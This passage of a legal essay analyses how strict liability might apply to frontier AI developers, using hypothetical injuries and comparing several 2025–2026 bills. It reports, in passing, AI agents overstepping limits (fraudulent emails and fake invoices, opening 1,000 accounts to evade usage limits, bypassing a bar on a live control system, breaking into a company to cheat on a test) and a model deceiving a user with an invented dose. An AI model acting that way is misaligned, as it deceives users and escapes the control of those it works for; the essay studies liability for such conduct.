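If a court tried to keep ordinary errors out of strict liability by counting only behaviour that threatens severe harm, it would still cover errors in hospitals and would exclude misaligned actions in offices. An invented dose can kill a child, while the agents that filled in visa forms by mistake threatened nobody's life. Severity also depends heavily on where a system is working, since a coding mistake that is trivial in a game can be deadly in a ventilator.

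A better test would be whether the system was pursuing its assigned task within the limits set for it. Weil's example of an alignment failure is an agent whose user asks it to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and shows the user fake invoices. These actions go beyond anything the user would have allowed, whereas the model that suggested the wrong disease was doing the task the doctor gave it.

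The result of this test is less certain for the invented dose. If the model confused two medicines, it made an ordinary error. If its written reasoning shows that it had found no guideline and made one up to satisfy the mother, it deceived her, which she would not have approved. The boy's injuries are the same either way, and his family would need the model's records to find out which happened.

Even records of a model's reasoning can mislead, because a mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer can be a simple slip. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, examined 132 cases in which models, mostly smaller ones, slipped while carrying out simple written procedures. In 42 of those cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different answer.

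It is also unclear how the test applies to some harms that result from a user's instructions. Weil discusses a coding agent told to collect data "as fast as possible". The agent gets around another company's usage limit by opening 1,000 accounts, and the company's system fails. Weil calls this "sort of an edge case", and his interviewer suggests that the user may be partly to blame for the careless wording.

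### Comparing models with people and simpler tools

Another way to draw the boundary is to ask whether a human professional or a narrow tool, such as a dosage calculator, would have made the same mistake. This is a version of the check that replaces explosives with a harmless load. Recent evidence shows that it is useful but limited.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four variants correctly, the average for those five models fell to about 86 percent.

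People working without calculators or the internet got about 91 percent of the original questions right. The researchers had kept a question only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one model failed it, which favoured the people, but the best models still did better. The exam didn't test medicine or professional programming, but its results don't support the idea that frontier models are abnormally dangerous because they make more mistakes than people.

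People and the models make different mistakes. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. If a court asked whether a person would have made exactly the same mistake, the answer would often be no, and strict liability would then cover many trivial slips.

The harm-within-the-risk limit concerns the kind of harm, so the comparison should be broader. Overdoses from wrong instructions are a familiar harm, even if a nurse would have caused one by misreading a label rather than by inventing a guideline. A court should then ask whether frontier models make such overdoses much more likely. If a dosage calculator or an ordinary pharmacist would almost never have given the mother a dangerous answer, her son's family has a serious argument that the model added a danger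 of its own.

The task test is the better starting point because it separates a system that does its job badly from one that does something else. The unpredictability description is mainly about the second kind. The comparison with people and simpler tools is useful when nobody can tell why the model acted as it did. But neither test will work if the judge describes the danger simply as "unreliable behaviour" rather than as something narrower, such as systems that deceive their users or exceed their permissions.

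### A coding mistake that blacks out a city

An electricity company asks a coding agent to tidy up a program that forecasts demand. In one line of code, the agent confuses kilowatts with megawatts. The company's tests miss the mistake, and the control system disconnects power lines it should have left connected. A city loses power for ten hours during a heat wave, and six people die.

If the judge classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous because it can attack power grids, the deaths did not result from that danger, even though they look like the harm the judge feared. The agent attacked nothing, and its hacking ability played no part. Similarly, the pedestrian's crushed leg may look just like an injury from an explosion, although no explosion caused it.

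The unpredictability description doesn't clearly cover ordinary errors either. The agent was doing its task, and human programmers confuse units too. Software faults disrupted power grids long before frontier AI. In 2003, a fault in an alarm system contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

The families' best argument is based on the catastrophic scale of the harm. If the judge was worried that AI might cut off a city's electricity, that is what happened, and the families could say it makes no difference whether an attack or a typing mistake caused it. New York's highest court reasoned similarly when it stopped distinguishing between damage from flying rocks and damage from shock waves.

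The developer would answer that any program connected to a power grid can cause a blackout. That is a good answer, because a danger that ordinary software shares can't make frontier AI abnormal. But a judge who had found frontier AI abnormal because of scale alone would find it hard to accept, since scale doesn't distinguish one cause of a blackout from another.

The result would change if the company had barred the agent from the live control system and the agent had got around the restriction to finish its work. The blackout would then result from a misaligned action, so the unpredictability description would cover it, even though the programming mistake was the same.

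The answer might also change if forty electricity companies had used the same model and received the same faulty line of code. AI systems may make the same mistake at forty companies in the same week, which human programmers are unlikely to do. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of a question about spatial relationships, although they had little trouble with the other three variants. Shared mistakes could therefore be a special danger of relying on a few models everywhere. The developer could reply that a bug in any widely sold program spreads in the same way, so the families would need evidence that the companies' previous software had been more varied.

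### A chatbot that encourages suicide

Under the task test, the chatbot's behaviour in the fourth case looks more like a misaligned action than an ordinary error, because its developer would not have approved of what it said and the man had not asked for encouragement. A judge worried about behaviour that developers can't control might therefore decide that the death falls within the risk.

Weil would leave such a death to negligence law, partly because the victim was the developer's own customer and his main concern is harm to outsiders. He told Cognitive Revolution that a model's potential to encourage someone to do something bad is not what makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous. He also doubts that strict liability should apply when a chatbot encourages its user to attack other people, because the system has not done the harmful thing itself. In 2024 he had described the danger more broadly,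 as "uncontrollable behavior".

The man's family would also have to get past the Third Restatement's exception for people who seek some benefit from the dangerous activity, since he chose to use the chatbot.

Ramakrishnan thinks it plausible that the family should recover without proving carelessness. He contrasts this case with one in which a lawyer truthfully tells a model that he is researching liability for AI, discusses with it how a model might respond to a depressed person, and uses facts from the conversation to end his own life. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable for that, because developers would then withhold much useful information. The model contributed to a suicide in both cases, but it did something plainly wrong only in the first.

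### What victims could claim instead

A victim whose injury falls outside the limit can still sue for negligence. The patient's family might have a claim against the doctor as well as the developer, and the mother could try to show that proper testing would have caught the false dose. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that this will be easier to show for some errors than others. The best model in their exam, GPT-6.2 Astra, made nearly all its mistakes on a small set of questions that it failed almost every time. A careful developer can find a repeated mistake by testing for it. But across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and mistakes on those questions are much easier to miss.

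Product liability, the law of defective products, helps plaintiffs less than its reputation for strictness suggests. Weil explains that it is truly strict only for manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from the intended design. AI models rarely have such defects, because every copy is the same. For a defective design, the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is close to proving negligence. Courts have also tended to treat software as a service, which puts it outside product liability. The injured crane worker may have a stronger case on this point if the code came built into the crane.

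A plaintiff might look for an alternative design in a competitor's model. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of their wrong exam answers, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. The mother might have checked the dose if the model had sounded unsure. But the researchers didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right, and a model that always sounds unsure gives no useful warning.

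In a suit over a chatbot, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025, sued OpenAI in California for product liability and negligence, and under the state's unfair competition law. They did not claim that OpenAI was carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some safety researchers and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health.

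State governments have relied instead on consumer protection laws, under which eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) lists dangerous medical advice and coaching people to commit suicide among their allegations. A claim that a company misled consumers about safety doesn't require a court to distinguish errors from misaligned actions, but such suits usually seek penalties and court orders, not compensation for a particular family. The eight suits are also less independent than their number suggests, because they share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

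### Treating a clear malfunction as evidence of negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes a change to negligence law that would help some of these victims. If a plaintiff showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, that would be enough for a jury to infer that the developer had been careless. Courts already allow this inference, under a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been negligent. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Under either version, the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful, a defense that strict liability does not allow.

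He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. They would apply to the four cases roughly as follows:

| Case | Would it be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it? | Does it violate a clear expectation of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong diagnosis | No | Probably not |
| Invented dose | Only if the person knew it was false | Yes |
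| Faulty crane code | No | Perhaps, if the developer had presented the code as safe to run |
| Encouragement of suicide | Yes | Yes |

The proposal would therefore help the boy's family and the lonely man's family even if a court held that strict liability covered neither injury. It would do little for the patient who received a plausible diagnosis. Ramakrishnan intends this because he wants developers to keep offering that kind of help.

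Strict liability would also reduce the need for expert witnesses, who may be hard to find. Many specialists used to work for the large developers and may still own shares in them, and independent testers depend on those companies for access to their models. One objection is that plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness will uncover less about how developers behave. Ramakrishnan replies that plaintiffs will still look for such evidence, because proof of bad conduct can bring larger damages, and he points to the detailed allegations in the Raine case.

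His proposal assumes that a clear malfunction is strong evidence of negligence, because the developer must either have missed a useful precaution or have released the model knowing of a serious risk. This is convincing when a chatbot repeatedly encourages suicide, but less so when it invents a single dose, since even the best models sometimes fail at simple tasks and nobody knows how to prevent every such failure. The developer could show the jury its tests and point out that the model answers millions of other medical questions correctly. If the jury decided that releasing the model was reasonable, the boy's family would recover nothing from the developer.

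## Bills that define the covered harms

A legislature can list the harms it wants frontier AI developers to pay for, or set a threshold of deaths or dollar losses, without deciding what makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous. A victim then has to show only that the injury fits the statute. One recent bill covers only disasters, another covers only hacking, and a third would have protected developers from liability for disasters.

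### The thresholds in the model Act

The AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act is a template that the Future of Life Institute published on 24 July 2026. It has a blank for the state's name and no legal force until a legislature passes it. It would make a frontier developer strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm" that its model causes, which means harm that results in at least one of these:

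- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The deaths or injuries can come from a single event or accumulate across all of one developer's models over any twelve months. Property damage also accumulates over twelve months. The infrastructure item has no numerical threshold. It uses a federal definition, which covers systems so vital that losing them would cripple national security, the economy or public health, and adds assets equally vital to the state.

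These thresholds depend mostly on how much harm occurred, not on what kind of danger produced it. If a model helped someone design a pathogen that killed 99 people and made 300 others ill without disrupting critical infrastructure, the outbreak would fall outside the definition. But if a judge had classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous because it could help people design pathogens, those deaths would be a clear case for strict liability under the common law.

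### Adding small harms together

The twelve-month totals have the opposite effect on ordinary errors. In the earlier example, a diagnostic tool misled doctors in one group of hospitals into missing 20 fatal illnesses a year but helped them catch 60 others. If five such groups use the tool, it causes 100 deaths a year and prevents 300. The 100 deaths meet the threshold, so at $5 million each the developer owes $500 million, with no reduction for the 300 deaths the tool prevented.

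The harm-within-the-risk limit would normally exclude deaths from misdiagnosis, because that risk isn't what makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous. The Act covers them because there are enough of them. Ramakrishnan's warning that strict liability would drive useful tools off the market is therefore a strong objection to the Act, although it was weak against strict liability with the limit.

The threshold also creates a sharp jump in what a developer owes. A company whose models cause 96 deaths in a year owes nothing under the Act, while one whose models cause 108 owes $540 million. The Act gives a developer near the threshold a very strong reason to prevent a few deaths, but it gives one far below the threshold no extra incentive, although negligence law still applies.

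The total covers all of one developer's models but not its competitors', so it also depends on how many customers the developer has. Suppose a company with 500 million users causes one death a year for every 4 million users, or 125 deaths, while a company with 20 million users causes one for every 250,000, or 80 deaths. Only the larger company is liable under the Act, although the smaller one causes sixteen times as many deaths per user.

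Victims would have trouble using these totals. The first family to lose someone can't know whether 99 more deaths will follow within the year. To sue under the Act, they would have to find the other victims and prove that the same developer's models caused those deaths too. It helps that the Act allows class actions and gives people six years to sue after they discover an injury, but the developer may hold the only records that connect the cases. The Future of Life Institute's summary defends strict liability by arguing that "victims can't prove what they can't see", and the same problem would arise here.

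A legislature could avoid most of these results by adding harms together only when they have the same cause. Forty blackouts from one faulty line of code would then count as one disaster, while a hundred unrelated misdiagnoses would each count separately.

### Autonomous action, misuse and published weights

Under the Act, a developer may not defend itself by arguing that its model "acted autonomously, acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design", or that the model had intelligence or intent. This rules out the argument that an AI agent's own decision broke the causal chain, as the mother mink's reaction did in *Madsen*.

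The drafters included no similar rule for human criminals, although the institute's summary uses a bioweapon as its main example. A developer could argue that the terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths in a bioweapon attack. The Second Restatement left the same question open. A legislature that wants to cover deliberate misuse should say so in the statute.

The Future of Life Institute's text has a special rule for developers that publish a model's weights. They are strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from "any deployment" of the model, or of any model derived from it, during the next five years. "Any deployment" presumably includes deployment by criminals. After five years, the special rule no longer applies to new harm, though the weights will still be circulating. If thieves take the weights, the developer hasn't released them, so the general rule applies,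 which has no five-year limit.

The rule for derived models could change the result in Ramakrishnan's example of a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. The original developer would be strictly liable if the wrong diagnoses were foreseeable and harmed enough people. The Act exempts universities from liability under it, but patients could still sue the university for negligence.

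### Which developers and models the Act covers

A company is a frontier developer under the Act if it controls a frontier model and has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations. (The Act puts this number in brackets so that each state can choose its own.) Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier.

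The Act applies its compute test to the company. One large training run makes a company responsible for its smaller models as well, if they are capable enough. The institute's summary instead describes the covered models as those "trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs", which would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models.

The Act's version is better, but it could still fail to cover a company that has never done a large training run. If the computing needed for the same abilities falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A new developer could then build an equally dangerous model while staying far below the threshold. Outsiders may not know whether a company is above the threshold, since Anthropic also wrote that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

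Under the Act's other test, a frontier model must handle at least two kinds of thinking, such as language and planning, and be able to cause harm on the scale of the thresholds. But because a hundred separate errors in a year can meet a threshold, almost any popular general-purpose model could pass this test. A legislature could drop the compute test and rely on capabilities alone, but it would need a stricter definition, and courts would then face the line-drawing problem that Ramakrishnan describes.

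### The common-law claim that the Act leaves open

Another provision could make the thresholds much less important. The Act declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is "an abnormally dangerous activity within the meaning of the common law", and a later section preserves every claim that victims already have. The families of the 99 people killed by the pathogen could therefore bring a common-law claim and cite this declaration. Their claim wouldn't have to meet the 100-death threshold, but the harm-within-the-risk limit would apply.

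The judge would then have to decide which danger the legislature meant. The Act's findings emphasise the size of the possible harm, so the judge would have to use the catastrophic-scale description, with its difficulties. The institute may not have intended this, since its summary describes the activity as ultrahazardous only when catastrophic harm results. A court could therefore read the declaration as an introduction to the Act's own liability rule, with no effect on smaller harms.

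It is also unclear whether the limit applies to claims under the Act. The phrase "all catastrophic harm" suggests that it doesn't. But courts often read proximate cause into statutes that don't mention it, and this Act mentions it in its rule for dividing damages among developers. If a court applied the limit, the hundred misdiagnoses would probably fall outside strict liability again.

### Proposals in Congress

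The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would address hacking by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. That law requires proof of intent, and Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that intent is hard to show when an AI agent acts by itself. Stanciuc also quotes Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

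The fullest description of the bill is in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Users who operate agents recklessly could also be liable. The standard for developers is close to negligence, although Hawley described it as "reckless design", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is narrower than negligence because it requires a company to consciously ignore a serious risk, not just overlook it.

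Frontier developers test their agents for hacking ability, so they would find it hard to deny knowing that the agents can hack. A case like the break-in at Hugging Face would therefore depend on whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. A jury could decide either way, because the company had tested its isolated environment but missed warning signs in May.

The bill's main advantage over section 20 is that hacking law already covers lost data and money. Hawley's examples were an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank. Section 20 would cover patients injured in the emergency room but not customers who couldn't withdraw their money. Most victims of the 2026 break-ins would have a better chance under this bill than under the common law of abnormally dangerous activities, even though they would have to show that the developer's safeguards were inadequate.

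Representative Lori Trahan's proposed Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when the developers' agents cause harm. The word "misconduct" suggests a narrower category than every mistake. A court would still have to decide whether an agent that confuses kilowatts with megawatts has committed misconduct or only performed poorly.

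Neither proposal has become law. Hawley's office announced his bill on 1 October 2026 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), published the same day, describes the bill as introduced. Trahan published hers on 7 October as a discussion draft, an early text for comment. Both face resistance from the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants developers to be liable but argues that existing law is enough, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also disagrees with Bessent and calls for three changes to the law.

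Two other drafts rely on product liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the AI LEAD Act would let victims and attorneys general sue over defective design or a failure to warn. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a state bill that would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. These bills have no disaster threshold, so they could help someone hurt by an ordinary error. But a victim suing over a defective design would usually have to show that a better design was available, which is close to proving negligence.

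### State bills in Rhode Island and Illinois

A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made a developer strictly liable if its model injured someone other than the user through conduct that would have been negligent, intentionally wrongful or criminal if a person had done it. The rule would not have applied if the user had intended the conduct or could reasonably have expected it. The bill did not pass in the 2025 session.

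Under this rule, liability depends on how well the model performed, however careful the developer was. A pharmacist who invented a dose for a child would be negligent, so the developer would pay for the boy's overdose. A careful doctor might make the same plausible but wrong diagnosis as the model, so the developer would owe nothing for it. This matches Weil's view that developers shouldn't pay for an AI system's mistake where a human professional wouldn't be liable. The rule also avoids the question of whether the model made an error or deceived the mother, which was the hardest part of that case under the common law.

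The Rhode Island test would be harder to apply where no person does comparable work. For example, no human security tester works for 34 hours without a break or tries thousands of targets in one session. A court could still ask whether a person with the same evidence as the model would have acted wrongfully by attacking a real company.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which did not become law, would have exempted developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their frontier models if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a weapon made with a model's help.

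The Illinois threshold would have made it harder for victims of the largest disasters to win damages. Victims of an attack that seriously injured 99 people could sue the developer for ordinary negligence, but if the attack seriously injured 100, all of them would have to prove recklessness. If companies need protection from losses that would bankrupt them, as supporters could argue, a cap on total damages would provide it and still leave victims some compensation.

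### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, and the Price-Anderson Act now combines strict liability with insurance and a cap on damages. Operators lose their usual defenses if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." To do so, the Commission must find both a substantial release of radioactive material or radiation beyond the site and substantial damage there.

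The definition therefore covers the kind of harm as well as its size. If a crane collapses at a nuclear plant and kills workers, the deaths don't result from the special danger of nuclear power, so the trigger doesn't apply, however many people die. The model AI Act has no equivalent to the release of radiation.

The nuclear trigger has been hard to meet. The commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American commercial plant, was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. People living nearby could still sue, but the operator kept its legal defenses. A trigger that requires substantial damage can exclude an accident that came close to being much worse.

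*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes copying the nuclear system for AI but with a wider trigger. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses", which includes near misses. The definition might combine sums of money, types of technical failure, types of threat such as biological weapons, and the people or systems affected, so it could specify the kind of danger, as the nuclear law does.

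Trout would make the developer the only party that victims can sue, cap its liability and require it to carry insurance. Having one liable party reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to the industry, since they don't have to cover several companies for the same disaster. But hospitals and electricity companies would face less pressure to use models carefully. Trout accepts this drawback because he expects users to have less control over harm as models become more autonomous.

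### Three cases under each proposal

The table compares the proposals using three cases from earlier sections. In the first, a man uses a model to start an epidemic that makes forty people ill and kills nine. In the second, the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded spreads to a hospital, crashes a system and causes a patient's death. In the third, a model invents a guideline, and a boy needs intensive care after taking ten times the safe dose. The table assumes that the developer's models cause no other serious harm that year.

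| Proposal | Epidemic | Hospital intrusion | Invented dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Act (claim under the Act) | No, too few victims | Only if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure | No, too few victims |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | No, nobody hacked anything | Yes, if the developer's precautions were inadequate | No |
| CLAIM Act draft | Unclear, because a person carried out the attack | Probably, even if the developer was careful | Unclear, because the model only answered a question |
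| Rhode Island bill | Probably not, because the user intended the harm | Probably, if a person would have been liable | Yes, if a careful pharmacist would not have given that answer |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No protection for the developer, so existing law applies | Same | Same |
| Critical AI Occurrence | Yes, if the disease could easily have spread | Perhaps, if the package could easily have disabled many hospitals | No |

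The model Act's liability rule is among the strictest, but it clearly covers none of these cases. If the developer's other models had caused 91 unrelated deaths that year, the nine epidemic deaths would bring the total to 100, and the Act would apply to all 100. Trout's proposal is the only one that probably covers the epidemic whatever else happened that year.

### A statutory list or the common-law test

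The best argument for a statute is that developers and insurers can read it before any harm occurs. A court can classify frontier AI only after someone has been hurt, and a court in another state may disagree. Weil prefers legislation for this reason. A number like 100 deaths is easier to apply than a phrase like "highly significant risk", at least when the deaths come from one event.

Certainty also makes insurance easier to sell, and insurance could change the decision of Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer, which chose the basic safety programme over the comprehensive one. If the developer had to buy insurance up to a cap, at a premium equal to its expected claims, the comprehensive programme would be its cheapest choice with any cap above $37.5 billion. A cap far below the example's $200 billion of damage can therefore still lead to the right decision. Trout thinks a cap much above $200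 billion would reduce AI companies' activity rather than make them more careful.

The calculation assumes that insurers can tell one safety programme from another. They would have few past disasters to learn from, so Trout expects them to model how accidents might happen, inspect developers and pay for safety research, as nuclear insurers do. He also points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares best practices. In one exceptional case, it got two of a utility's top executives fired by telling the board and the regulator that its warnings had been ignored. AI insurers would start with less knowledge, because engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands how frontier models fail. The model Act has no insurance requirement or cap, so it doesn't solve this problem, however clear its thresholds are.

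The common-law test deals better with harms that nobody thought to list. At the Senate hearing on rogue agents, the law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, though he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. A legislature that wrote a list a few years ago would probably have included pathogens and attacks on power grids, but it might not have thought of agents that break into another company to cheat on a test. A judge who had imposed strict liability because systems exceed their permissions could apply the same reasoning to the break-in without waiting for the legislature to amend its list.

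A judge still can't extend strict liability to a harm unrelated to the stated danger, and may have described that danger too vaguely to help the next court. A legislature could combine the two approaches by declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous, naming its dangers, and leaving courts to decide which injuries result from them. It could then use dollar thresholds only to set insurance requirements and caps. The model Act already contains the declaration and preserves common-law claims, so it would mainly need the list of dangers and the insurance rules.
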